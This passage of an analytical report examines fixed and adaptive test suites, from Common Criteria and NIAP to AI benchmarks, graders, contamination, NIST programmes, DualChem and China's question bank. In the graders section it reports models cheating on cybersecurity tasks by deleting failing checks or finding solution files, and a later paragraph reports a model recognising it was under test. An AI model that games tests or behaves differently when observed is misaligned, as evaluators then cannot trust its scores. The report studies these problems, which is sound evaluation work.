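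These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes mostly from people who ran, sold or used the programme. Nobody had measured whether evaluated products suffered fewer break-ins. NIAP had not collected figures on the flaws that laboratories found, partly because the laboratories had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. Vendors also did not have to fix every flaw. A vendor could remove the faulty feature from the scope of the evaluation and still sell the product with that feature. An agency that bought the product without reading the security target might not know that the feature had been excluded.

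Speed was the clearest problem. Ten of the 18 agencies complained that the versions on the list were not the latest, and seven could not find the kind of product they needed. Vendors typically spent about six months preparing documents before testing could begin. In the 2005 fiscal year, NIAP lost about ten of its validators, who review the laboratories' work, and replacements took one to two years to train. Meanwhile, the number of products under evaluation had grown from about 20 in 2002 to 142. The cryptographic programme later had the same shortage of government reviewers.

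NIAP has since moved away from assurance levels. It now requires a product to conform to an approved protection profile for its type, which contains the requirements and the tests. This makes competing products easier to compare and stops vendors from choosing easy requirements for their own products. It also makes the evaluation more like a fixed test suite, with the same drawbacks. A new kind of product can't be evaluated until somebody writes a profile for it, and features outside the profile may go untested. GAO's figures predate the change, so they cannot show whether it made evaluations faster.

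### Vendor payment and laboratory shopping

A vendor in NIAP's programme could choose any of ten accredited laboratories and negotiate the price. This competition gives laboratories a reason to work quickly and cheaply. It also lets a vendor pick the laboratory with the most lenient reputation, or try a second when the first finds a serious problem. This practice, known as laboratory shopping, can do harm even if every laboratory is honest. If each laboratory independently has a 10 per cent chance of missing a certain fault, a vendor willing to try five has a chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of finding one that misses it.

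It is hard to know how often testing produces unsound certificates, partly because an evaluation that a vendor abandons usually leaves no public record. *Assurance by Principle* (Spencer, 2023), a study of British security testing, drew on more than 30 interviews with evaluators, developers, policymakers and others. Some interviewees described "gamed" evaluations, and Spencer found widespread cynicism about whose interests evaluators really serve. The interviews show that people in the field distrust the arrangement, but they can't show how common unsound certificates are.

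Spencer recommends a central registry and a rule that each new evaluation must refer to all earlier reports on the product, whichever laboratory wrote them. This would make a vendor's second attempt visible, but it would not stop the vendor from choosing a lenient laboratory the first time. Close government supervision also helps. NIAP's validators reviewed results during the evaluation, so they could notice problems before the final report. Spencer also warns of the opposite conflict of interest, in which evaluators might describe a claim as unproven to sell the vendor more testing.

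There is firmer evidence of vendor influence at the voting laboratories, where it came through the content of the tests, which Ciber let manufacturers supply. This saves a laboratory money, and the manufacturer knows the product best, but the tests may miss problems that the manufacturer has overlooked or would prefer not to find. The EAC addressed this directly by banning manufacturers' test plans, but the ban did not address payment.

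### Britain's move away from pass or fail

The UK tried several kinds of fixed security standard before changing its approach. Spencer traces complaints about the cost and delay of such standards back to the first standardized scheme, which the United States launched in 1985. Common Criteria later drew the same complaints, and people doubted its value when vulnerabilities were found in certified products. In 2011 the UK introduced a lighter national scheme, Commercial Product Assurance, but vendors' participation was patchy and critics said it encouraged box-ticking.

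The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency, stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates on 1 October 2019. NCSC's *Common Criteria* explains that evaluating individual products had become less relevant to security as a whole, and that few developers or buyers in Britain wanted certification. The agency announced the end of Commercial Product Assurance the following year. According to Spencer, policymakers also worried that a buyer might choose a certified product over a better uncertified one because the certificate would deflect blame if something went wrong.

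The replacement is principles-based assurance. An NCSC official quoted in UKAuthority's *NCSC points to principles based assurance for technology* said checklists work best "in a static environment, where threats don't change much". After an explosion destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, Lord Cullen similarly argued that safety regulations should set objectives and leave companies to work out how to meet them.

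*Making Principles Based Assurance a reality*, by Duncan A, the NCSC's technical director for assurance, describes how the method works. The NCSC publishes broad principles and breaks each one into specific claims. The developer adapts the claims to its product, and an assessor gathers evidence for and against them. If the evidence for a claim is weak, the report describes this as a risk the buyer will have to manage.

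Spencer gives a fictional finding, in the style of an older UK scheme for tailored evaluations, about a product that is claimed to log every change to its configuration. The finding is that the logs are very limited and nobody reviews them unless an incident makes it necessary. The product might fail under a pass-or-fail standard. If a report explains the weakness instead, a buyer who already records such changes by other means can accept the product, and another buyer can reject it.

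Progress has been slow. Duncan A wrote in December 2022 that a limited launch would follow in 2023 and a wider one from April 2024. The NCSC unveiled its network of Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, the private laboratories that do the work, at a conference in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Launches New Cybersecurity Assessment Initiatives to Drive Secure by Design* (2025). NCC Group (2025) said in July that year that it was one of the first three laboratories. Infinum, which joined later, counts four in *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*. The first products had received their reports by the end of January 2026, as the NCSC announced in *One small step for Cyber Resilience Test Facilities, one giant leap* (2026).

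The scheme also has modest aims so far. NCSC's *Principles Based Assurance (PBA)* says the scheme assesses resilience against a "commodity threat", which roughly means attackers who use widely available tools. Developers can assess their own products when buyers need less confidence. *Inside the NCSC's Cyber Resilience Testing (CRT)*, by the British standards and testing company BSI, adds that the scheme issues no certificates, sets no minimum level and doesn't require government buyers to use it. BSI still expects most systems sold to the UK government to need some assessment of this kind eventually.

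It is too early to tell whether buyers will make better decisions. They have to understand a report, which takes more skill than checking a list. The results will also be harder to compare. Spencer expects that it may remain unclear what counts as an equivalent evaluation for two different products, and that some laboratories may become known for being more cautious than others. Companies may also keep describing assessments as if they were passes. When Becrypt (2026), a British software company, announced one of the first assessments, it said that its operating system had been "successfully evaluated".

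Britain has kept some of the benefits of fixed standards. It still recognizes Common Criteria certificates from other countries, so British buyers can go on using certificates that other governments pay to oversee. It also helps write the protection profiles that member countries share.

### Where the failures came from

A less predictable test would have been enough to prevent the eClinicalWorks and Volkswagen failures. Paying the testers differently would have done little, since the vendors deceived them, and faster testing would have caught nothing more. The fixed test, or at least its pass-or-fail result, also let British buyers shift blame onto a certificate.

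Ciber would have done better with a fixed test suite, because without one it depended on what manufacturers gave it. Money was probably also part of the problem. A laboratory funded by manufacturers' fees has little reason to develop demanding tests at its own expense, and the head of Ciber's testing practice said the parent company would not allow staff enough time for quality management. But Wyle worked in the same market and kept much better records, so the source of the fees can't be the whole explanation. The case against vendor payment is stronger where the vendor also controls the terms of the test, by choosing the laboratory or dropping a faulty feature from the evaluation.

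Delay caused most of what agencies disliked about Common Criteria. NIAP's list included out-of-date versions because preparation, testing and review took longer than vendors took to release new ones. This would have happened even with honest vendors and excellent laboratories, and faster releases would have made it worse.

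## Can a fixed test suite measure an AI system?

An agency can learn something about an AI system from a fixed test suite, but much less than it can about an encryption module. Cryptographic testing depends on a complete specification, repeatable outputs, an exact test oracle and a fixed version, and an AI system does not fully meet any of these four conditions. Its developer may also have trained it on the test questions, and even a good test can soon become too easy for new models.

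Governments and companies still use fixed suites for AI, mostly benchmarks, because they make tests easy to repeat and systems easy to compare. The conditions for trusting a score nearly hold for some narrow tasks but hardly hold at all for open-ended work.

### Choosing what to test

The AES standard defines the right output for encryption, but no document defines the right output for a system that summarizes reports. Two good summaries of the same report may have almost no sentences in common, and readers may disagree about which details mattered. Whoever writes the test has to pick a sample of tasks and decide what counts as a good answer, and both choices affect the score.

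The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together public bodies from ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. Its advice for outside evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026), begins by recommending that they define what they want to measure before they run any tests, and state what the tests leave out. A company that screens job applicants, for example, might care most about not missing strong candidates or about filtering out weak ones, and the same system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

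In an undated draft on AI measurement, NIST also doubted that a single method could meaningfully measure all of AI, and said the agency could not address every application itself. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method that organizations can use to build their own assessments. This approach is sensible, but it gives up the main advantage of a fixed suite, which is that every product gets the same test.

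Even a carefully made benchmark may cover less than its subject suggests. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduced MedChemBench, which tests how well models interpret molecular structures and experimental results. Its 99 questions come from 117 papers and patents, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI推出MedChemBench基准，评估AI辅助药物研发能力* (IT之家, 2026). OpenAI cautioned that the results can't establish whether a model could discover a new drug or improve decisions in a laboratory.

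### Answers that change between runs

Generative AI produces its output by sampling from probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong answer the next. Dobriban (2025) notes in *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* that these methods don't guarantee correct output by default. Testers can reduce the variation by setting a model's "temperature" to zero, which makes it choose the most likely next piece of text each time. Some variation remains, partly because a provider's computers process requests in batches, which can affect the result.

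Testers therefore need to run each task several times and decide how to combine the results. If a system has a 60 per cent chance of completing each task and gets three attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. Its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent. A tester could honestly report 94, 60 or 22 per cent for the same system.

The right choice depends on the use. One success in three may be enough for a programmer who can check each attempt, or for an attacker who needs to break in only once. A clerk who relies on the first answer needs consistency. *VIALS-AA* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tested models on 161 tasks about scientific images, three times each. The leading model, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three attempts right on 103 tasks, or 64 per cent. Models that solved similar numbers of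 tasks at least once differed much more in how consistently they solved them.

### Imperfect graders

Marking is easy when a question has one right letter or number. Free text is harder to mark because a correct answer can take many forms, and a program that looks for particular words will reject some good answers. Human experts can judge the meaning, but they are slow and expensive. Evaluators therefore often have another language model mark the answers using a written rubric, but that model also makes mistakes.

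Grading errors can shift a score a good deal. Let p be the true share of good answers, m the share of good answers that the grader wrongly fails, and f the share of bad answers that it wrongly passes. The reported score is

s = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f

If a system answers 95 per cent of questions correctly, and the grader marks 5 per cent of right answers wrong and 5 per cent of wrong answers right, the score is 90.5 per cent. Asking more questions won't fix this, because the grader will keep making mistakes at the same rate. A tester who knows both error rates can calculate the system's true accuracy from its score. For this reason, among others, the International Network advises evaluators to compare an automatic grader with human judgements on a representative sample. The correction depends on the quality of that sample, and it can mislead if the grader marks one model's style more harshly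 than another's.

A grader that checks only the final result can also count cheating as success. A model might search for the answer online, delete the check it was failing or find a solution file that somebody left on the test computer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. Testers can cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and read the records of what the model did, but both take more work than counting correct answers.

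### Prompts, tools and effort

Even a fixed version of an AI system can get different scores depending on the wording of the instructions, the tools available to it, how much computing it can use for reasoning, and which company runs it. Some providers store a model's numbers less precisely to save money, or limit how much text it can take in at once, and either change can make the same model less capable.

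Elicitation means finding settings that bring out what a model can do. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is, but a tester who keeps adjusting the prompt until the score rises may end up with a prompt that suits only those questions. The International Network suggests splitting the questions, using perhaps 70 to 80 per cent for adjustments and the rest for the reported score. This protects the score from that tuning but uses up most of the test. If the tester reserves a quarter of a 400-question benchmark, the final score is based on 100 questions.

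Models usually score higher when they reason more. OpenAI found that higher effort settings raised scores on MedChemBench, though large differences between some models remained. On Artificial Analysis' image tasks, the cost per task varied nearly 100-fold between models. If a table of scores omits the settings and cost, differences in the scores may therefore reflect budgets as much as the models' abilities.

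Using the same prompt and settings for every model makes the results easy to reproduce, but it isn't always the fairest choice, because one model may need different instructions to do its best. The choice of settings should depend on the purpose of the test. An agency buying a system needs to know how it performs with the agency's own settings, while an agency worried about misuse needs to know the most that a determined user could get out of it. In both cases, the scoring should stay the same for every model.

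Models also sometimes recognise that they are in a test, or wrongly conclude that real people are part of one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an October report for AISI, found that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often did this in experiments.

### Leaked questions and outgrown tests

When test questions get into a model's training data, the model can score well by remembering them. Researchers call this contamination. If 20 per cent of the questions have leaked, and a model gets all of those right and 70 per cent of the rest, its score is

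0.20 + 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.76

The extra six points come from memory. This can happen without the developer cheating, because models train on huge collections of text that may include the benchmark or the papers it is based on. OpenAI couldn't rule out that models had trained on the published sources used for MedChemBench.

NIST's encryption tests avoid this problem by generating new questions automatically, but writing and checking new chemistry questions takes experts. Test owners therefore try to keep their existing questions private. But testing a model on its developer's computers sends the questions to the developer, so the owner has to either trust the developer not to keep them or run the model somewhere else. Even a private test can leak gradually if developers see their scores often enough.

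A test can stop being useful even if it never leaks. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the test can no longer separate them, and evaluators call it saturated. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests were saturated. A harder group of tasks still distinguished between models, and recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that might matter for real-world risks. An average over all the tasks could understate this progress.

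Part of MedChemBench was nearly saturated when OpenAI published it. GPT-6.2 Astra got 95.4 per cent of the available points for assembling molecular structures, but only about half for choosing compounds and predicting numerical properties. Its overall score was 84.5 per cent, compared with 58.2 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If scores kept rising at that rate, a government test revised every five years would be too easy for much of that time.

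Saturation matters less if a test only has to set a minimum. Every good encryption module should get full marks on the AES test, which doesn't need to rank them. Saturation matters much more in tests of dangerous abilities, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish a moderately dangerous model from a very dangerous one.

### How much a score can prove

Suppose none of these problems arises and a system answers 380 of 400 questions correctly, or 95 per cent. If the questions are a random sample of a larger set, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is

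1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 400) ≈ 0.021

or about two percentage points either way. With only 100 questions left after elicitation, it would be about four points. A difference of one point between two products is then weak grounds for preferring one of them.

The same arithmetic applies to published tables. GPT-6.2 Astra led GPT-6 Astra by 1.2 points on MedChemBench. With 99 questions, the margin of error on each score could be as large as seven points if the questions are treated as a sample from a wider field. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol was 26 points, far more than the choice of questions could explain.

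The rarer a failure is, the more trials a tester needs to rule it out. If a system fails with probability r on each independent trial, the chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is below 5 per cent when r is above about 3/n, so a tester who sees no failures can reject those values of r. For example, 300 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 1 per cent.

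| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 30 | about 50 |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | about 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | about 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | about 47,000 |

A test of 30,000 short questions can run fairly quickly. If each trial is an agent doing an hour's work, the same test takes more than three years of running time, though many copies can run at once. The grading also has to be extremely accurate. If one answer in 10,000 is a real failure and the grader wrongly flags one good answer in 100, 30,000 trials produce about three real failures and 300 false alarms, and someone has to tell them apart.

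The trials must also be independent and resemble the system's real work. Asking one question 300 times shows only how the system handles that question. Random trials are even less useful for predicting how a system will perform under attack, because attackers deliberately search for the rare input that makes it fail.

### NIST's guidance on benchmarks

NIST issued two documents early in 2026 that deal with these problems. The first, draft AI 800-2, covers benchmarks that a computer can run and mark. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's three parts: setting goals and choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The practices are voluntary, and NIST acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective.

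Written practices could help with accreditation, because an assessor could check whether a laboratory recorded its settings or tested its grader. But the evaluator still chooses the benchmark, so two laboratories could both comply and measure different things, as they could under the EU's AI Act.

The second document, AI 800-3, is about statistics. NIST's *New Report* summarizes it and distinguishes two common meanings of "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the exact questions in the test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

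A tester can be surer of a model's benchmark accuracy than of its generalized accuracy. If a model always gets the same 380 of 400 questions right and the other 20 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95 per cent, and running the test again would give the same score. But another 400 questions of the same kind could easily include 15 or 25 that it can't answer, so its generalized accuracy is still uncertain by about two points. NIST found that one model can be significantly better than another in benchmark accuracy without being significantly better in generalized accuracy, which is usually what a buyer cares about.

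NIST also recommends considering a type of statistical model that other fields use widely but AI evaluators do not. In its simplest form, it treats the chance P of a correct answer as the result of a contest between the model and the question:

log(P / (1 − P)) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question

Fitting this to many results at once gives estimates of both quantities, often with less uncertainty than a plain average. It also requires extra assumptions, which the tester has to check. NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three common benchmarks. On one set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A suite that relies on human ratings of difficulty may therefore mislabel which questions are hard for AI.

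Testers can also use the method to decide whether to add new questions or repeat existing ones. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent both on word problems about simple tables and on questions about whether an argument was logically valid. Compared with the logic test, the models' answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run, but their scores varied more between questions. The table test would therefore benefit more from added questions, and the logic test from repeated ones.

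### Hidden data at NIST

NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) in July 2026 to test models on sequestered data, which it keeps from developers. Taking part is voluntary. One group of participants supplies data and a task, and another supplies models. NIST runs the tests and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The data can be sensitive but not classified.

The first three tasks use images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *Human Genome Variant Curation* (2026) specifies the genomics task. A model is given an image of DNA sequencing data from a small region of the genome and a list of variants, or differences from a reference genome, that the region supposedly contains. It must decide whether the list is entirely correct. The task has 10,000 images, mostly from difficult regions, and experts have confirmed the reference answers.

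NIST scores the task by averaging two error rates:

C = (P_miss + P_false alarm) / 2

A miss means the model accepted a list that contained an error, and a false alarm means it rejected a correct one. A model that accepts every list has a miss rate of 100 per cent and no false alarms, so it scores 0.5, the same as random guessing. Counting right answers would give that model a misleadingly high score if most of the lists were correct. NIST estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results and calculating how much the score changes.

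This task comes fairly close to the conditions that make encryption suitable for fixed tests. It has a definite answer, a simple marking rule and enough items to keep the sampling error small, but it covers very little. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on the current tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. NIST hopes that some generalization will be possible once there are many more tasks.

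According to its road map, NIST (2026) aims to have hundreds of tests in the long term, but the programme started with three tests and the results of one model. Reaching that aim may take a while. NIST plans four phases and has given no dates for the later ones, because their timing depends on its capacity and on how many organizations take part.

NIST's face recognition tests show that hidden test data can stay useful for a long time. The tests began in 2000, and NIST has accepted new software on a continuing basis since 2017. A developer sends NIST a working program, and NIST runs it on its own computers using photographs that the developer never receives. The results include how often the program matches pictures of two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. NIST publishes the error rates but does not certify the products.

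These tests have lasted partly because their central question, whether two photographs show the same person, has a definite answer. The software is also small enough for developers to give NIST a copy. The developer of a leading language model would probably be much less willing to do that, and NIST would need far more computing power to run the model.

### DualChem

Scale AI, a company that builds AI evaluations, released DualChem in October 2026. It was the first benchmark from Scale's February 2025 research agreement with CAISI, NIST's AI testing centre. Government experts helped decide the benchmark's scope and question categories, according to *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026).

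The DualChem benchmark covers chemistry that could serve either legitimate research or a harmful purpose. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that experts selected its 600 questions and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally scored about 50 per cent, and the best scored about 67 per cent. By the usual formula, a score from 600 questions has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so DualChem can distinguish the best models from typical ones but not from close rivals.

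Scale keeps the data private so that developers can't train on it. The company's policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. DualChem is still far from saturated, so it can measure improvement for a while.

It is less clear how the government should respond to a high score, because a more accurate answer is more useful both to an honest chemist and to someone making a weapon. Scale therefore also looked at whether models recognised the risk. Models often disagreed with experts about how serious a question was, and they usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dual-use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but did not find that pattern. These results don't establish a fixed pass mark, because people first have to decide how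 much legitimate chemistry they would give up to make misuse harder. Fenkell said the policy decisions belong to the government.

### China's question bank

China has gone further than the United States in setting pass rates. Its current national standard for generative AI services took effect on 1 November 2025 and is aimed mainly at public services that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, lists 31 risks. They include incitement to overthrow the socialist system, ethnic and sex discrimination, disclosure of trade secrets, and serious inaccuracy in services such as medical advice.

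An appendix describes three banks of test questions. Testers draw random samples from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5% |

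The third bank prevents a model from passing by refusing every sensitive question. It must cover subjects such as China's political system, history, geography and ethnic groups, as well as gender and health. For the 90 per cent test, people mark one sample and software, such as keyword filters, marks another.

The appendix is formally "for reference", but the 90 per cent rate also appears among the main requirements. It allows up to 100 answers in a sample of 1,000 to contain one of the listed risks. The questions concentrate on sensitive subjects, so this doesn't imply that one in ten ordinary conversations would contain such a risk. The rate gives a minor business violation the same weight as a serious threat to someone's health.

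The samples are large enough to catch clear failures, though borderline results depend partly on luck. A model whose true rate was 88 per cent would pass one of the 1,000-question checks only about 3 per cent of the time. The refusal sample is smaller, so a model that refused 93 per cent of such questions, two points below the requirement, would pass that part about 10 per cent of the time.

The standard sets the number of questions and their subjects, but the questions themselves should change at least once a month. Regular changes make memorization less useful, but they also make results from different months harder to compare, because some question banks can be considerably easier than others. The standard also suggests that developers use a bank of risk questions to improve their models and then retest them. This is a reasonable way to make a model safer, but if the same questions appear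 in the assessment, a pass may only show that the developer has dealt with those questions.

### Regression, minimums and narrow comparisons

A fixed suite works best for checking whether a new version of a system is worse than the old one. Both versions answer the same questions, so the tester can ignore those whose results did not change. If the old version got 380 of 400 questions right and the new one gets 372, the scores treated as two separate samples have margins of error too wide to establish a decline. But the new version may have got ten questions wrong that the old one got right, and only two right that the old one got wrong. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 4 per cent of the time. The tester therefore has good reason to look at those ten questions, even if the suite is saturated or some of its questions have leaked.

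A suite can also set a minimum. An agency can reasonably reject a system that keeps failing simple examples of the work it is meant to do, provided the tester has ruled out a bad prompt or a faulty connection. Passing is weaker evidence, because the training data may have included similar questions and the system may fail on harder ones. In tests for dangerous abilities, success is the stronger evidence, since a model that completes a difficult task without cheating can do at least that much. A low score can't show that a model is safe, because it might have succeeded with a better prompt.

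Comparisons work when the task is narrow and the testers report the settings and cost of each run. A hospital choosing a model to check lists of genetic variants could learn a lot from two models' scores on NIST's 10,000 images, but those scores would be little help in choosing a model to read X-rays.

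## Can tests adapt to the system and still give comparable scores?

Two systems that answered different questions can still get comparable scores if the tester has already measured how hard each question is. Boards that license doctors and nurses rely on this in exams that adapt to the candidate. For AI, the method works well on systems similar to those used to measure the questions' difficulty, but much less well on a new system stronger than all of them, which is often the system a government most wants to test.

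Much of the effort of running a fixed suite goes to questions that are far too easy or too hard for the system being tested. In adaptive evaluation, earlier results determine which questions come next or when testing stops. Test owners can also replace questions over time, or generate new ones for each system. Each kind of change affects comparability differently.

### Choosing the next question

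Item response theory (IRT) comes from educational testing. The model of ability and difficulty that NIST tried on 22 language models was its simplest form, the Rasch model. Many adaptive tests of AI add a second property for each question:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the system's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the system has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, a, measures how sharply that chance rises with ability. Strong and weak systems do about equally well on a question with low discrimination, often because its official answer is wrong.

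The tester first has to calibrate the questions. As Stanford CRFM's *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation* (2025) explains for the Rasch model, this means using many AI models' answers to estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty. The tester then treats the question estimates as known and estimates only the ability, θ, of each new system.

The information in one answer is

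I = a²P(1 − P)

which is greatest when the system has an even chance of being right. Suppose a = 1.5. A question at the system's own level carries 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.56 units of information. If the question is 3 units too easy, the system has a 98.9 per cent chance of answering correctly, and the information falls to 0.024, about 23 times less. The standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Getting it down to 0.3 takes 20 questions at the right level, or about 455 of the easy ones.

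An adaptive test usually starts with a question of medium difficulty. After each answer, a program updates the estimate of θ and picks the unused question that gives the most information at that level. The test ends after a set number of questions, or once the standard error is small enough.

### How much the experiments saved

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) calibrated six benchmarks on 102 language models and followed six other models through their training. It used a model's result on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests a similar skill. With ten questions, predictions from the adaptive test were off by about 10 places on average, compared with 20 for random questions scored in the usual way. More than half of that improvement came from IRT scoring, which helped even when the questions were random. With 500 questions, the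 adaptive test was only slightly better, at 8.3 places against 9.1.

On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the adaptive test used a fiftieth as many questions as random sampling, yet gave better predictions and steadier scores. It also included fewer mislabelled questions, with an average of 0.01 in a 100-question test, against 0.75 for random sampling.

Other researchers have tested finished models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models and then needed 30 to 89 questions per benchmark. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models with a secret bank of Chinese medical questions, calibrated on the answers of more than 40,000 medical students. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item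 Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on six safety benchmarks, whose topics include harmful requests and dangerous knowledge of biology.

The table compares some of their adaptive tests with random selection. Errors are in units of ability, and a rank correlation of 1 means the models ranked in the same order as on the full set.

| Study | Test | Questions asked | Full set | Adaptive result | Random result |
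|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | HellaSwag, on everyday situations | 41 | 5,600 | Error of 0.157 | Error of 0.240, with 100 questions |
| Zheng and colleagues | Medical knowledge | 37 on average | 2,815 | Error of 0.150 | Error of 0.174, averaging 100 tests |
| Spagliardi and colleagues | AIR-Bench 2024, on risky requests | 6 | 5,694 | Rank correlation of 0.91 | Rank correlation of 0.73 |
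| Spagliardi and colleagues | SafetyBench, on safety knowledge | About 3,000 | 11,435 | Rank correlation of 0.82 | Rank correlation of 0.97 |

Most of the reduction in test length comes from asking only a sample of the questions, however that sample is chosen. In a simulation by Zheng and colleagues, random selection reached a reliability of 0.90 after an average of 89 of the 2,815 questions, and adaptive selection reached it after 58. The further reduction of about a third is useful, but random selection had already removed 97 per cent of the questions. The gain over random selection was similarly modest in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of an AI agent whose developers kept changing it. With 100 test cases, about a fifth of the total, estimates of the agent's pass rate were off by an average of 3.0 percentage points with random selection and 2.3 with an IRT-based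 method.

Adaptive selection can also do worse than random selection, as it did on SafetyBench. Roughly ranking models is also easier than deciding whether a model passes. Six questions may be enough to rank models on AIR-Bench, but they are too few to establish that a model fails less than 5 per cent of the time.

### Comparing two ability scores

If two systems each have an ability score with a standard error of 0.3, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42, so a gap of less than about 0.83 could easily be due to chance. On the full medical bank, the top 14 models were within 0.8 units of one another, so a short test with a standard error of 0.3 shouldn't be able to rank them reliably. Halving that error would take about four times as many questions. Yet Zheng and colleagues report that their short and full tests ranked all 38 models identically. That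 result is surprisingly good, and a laboratory should want to see it repeated before relying on it.

An ability score also measures something slightly different from the percentage of right answers. Li and colleagues describe two models that both got 83.3 per cent on WinoGrande, a test of common sense, but had ability scores of 1.2 and 0.6 because one had done better on the harder questions. If a standard sets its pass mark as a percentage, the laboratory has to convert the ability score back. In the same study, the converted scores were off by about 2 percentage points on HellaSwag and 5 on WinoGrande, about the same error as with 100 random questions. The adaptive tests needed fewer questions, but a system near the pass mark could still be wrongly passed or failed.

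The mix of subjects can differ too. If chemistry questions separate models best, the program may give one system mostly chemistry questions and another mostly biology questions. Test designers prevent this by setting a quota for each subject, although this means using some less informative questions.

### Stopping when the result is clear

A test can also ask every system questions from the same random sequence and adapt only its length. The standard method is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Suppose a laboratory wants to accept systems that fail 2 per cent of the time and reject those that fail 5 per cent of the time, with a 5 per cent chance of error in each case. It starts with a ratio R = 1 and updates it after every trial:

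- after a failure, it multiplies R by 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5
- after a success, it multiplies R by 0.95 / 0.98 ≈ 0.969

The ratio compares how well the two failure rates explain the results so far. The laboratory rejects the system if R reaches 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 and accepts it if R falls to 1/19. Since 0.969 multiplied by itself 95 times is just under 1/19, 95 successes in a row are enough to accept. A test of fixed size would need about

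[1.645 × (√(0.02 × 0.98) + √(0.05 × 0.95)) / 0.03]² ≈ 385 trials

for the same error rates.

A system that fails 2 per cent of the time has only a 15 per cent chance of passing by the shortest route, 95 trials without a failure. Each failure adds about 30 to the number of successes it needs, and four failures in the first 27 trials are enough to reject it. On average, the test takes about 220 trials for a system with a 2 per cent failure rate and 165 for one with a 5 per cent rate. The average is highest, at around 300 trials, for failure rates between those two, and some runs exceed 385. The laboratory therefore needs a maximum length and a rule for tests that reach it.

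Passes under this test are comparable because every system faced the same rule and the same risk of error. The number of trials a system needed to pass is a poor score, however, because the difference between passing after 95 trials and passing after 250 may be due to chance.

Wald's test gives a decision, but an agency may also want an estimate of the failure rate. An ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval is designed for a sample size that the tester chose beforehand. If the tester instead calculates an interval at ten evenly spaced points during the test, the chance that at least one interval excludes the true failure rate rises from 5 to about 19 per cent. A laboratory that wanted to please a vendor could exploit this by stopping when the results looked favourable.

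A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that solves this problem. For an ordinary interval Cₙ after n trials, the guarantee applies to each n separately:

for each n, P(true rate is in Cₙ) ≥ 0.95

A confidence sequence has a stronger guarantee:

P(true rate is in Cₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95

The crucial difference, according to *Confidence Horizons* (2026), is that "for every n" has moved inside the probability. The tester can therefore check the results after every trial and stop at any time. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) shows how to build such intervals so that they keep narrowing as results come in, without assuming that the data follow a particular distribution.

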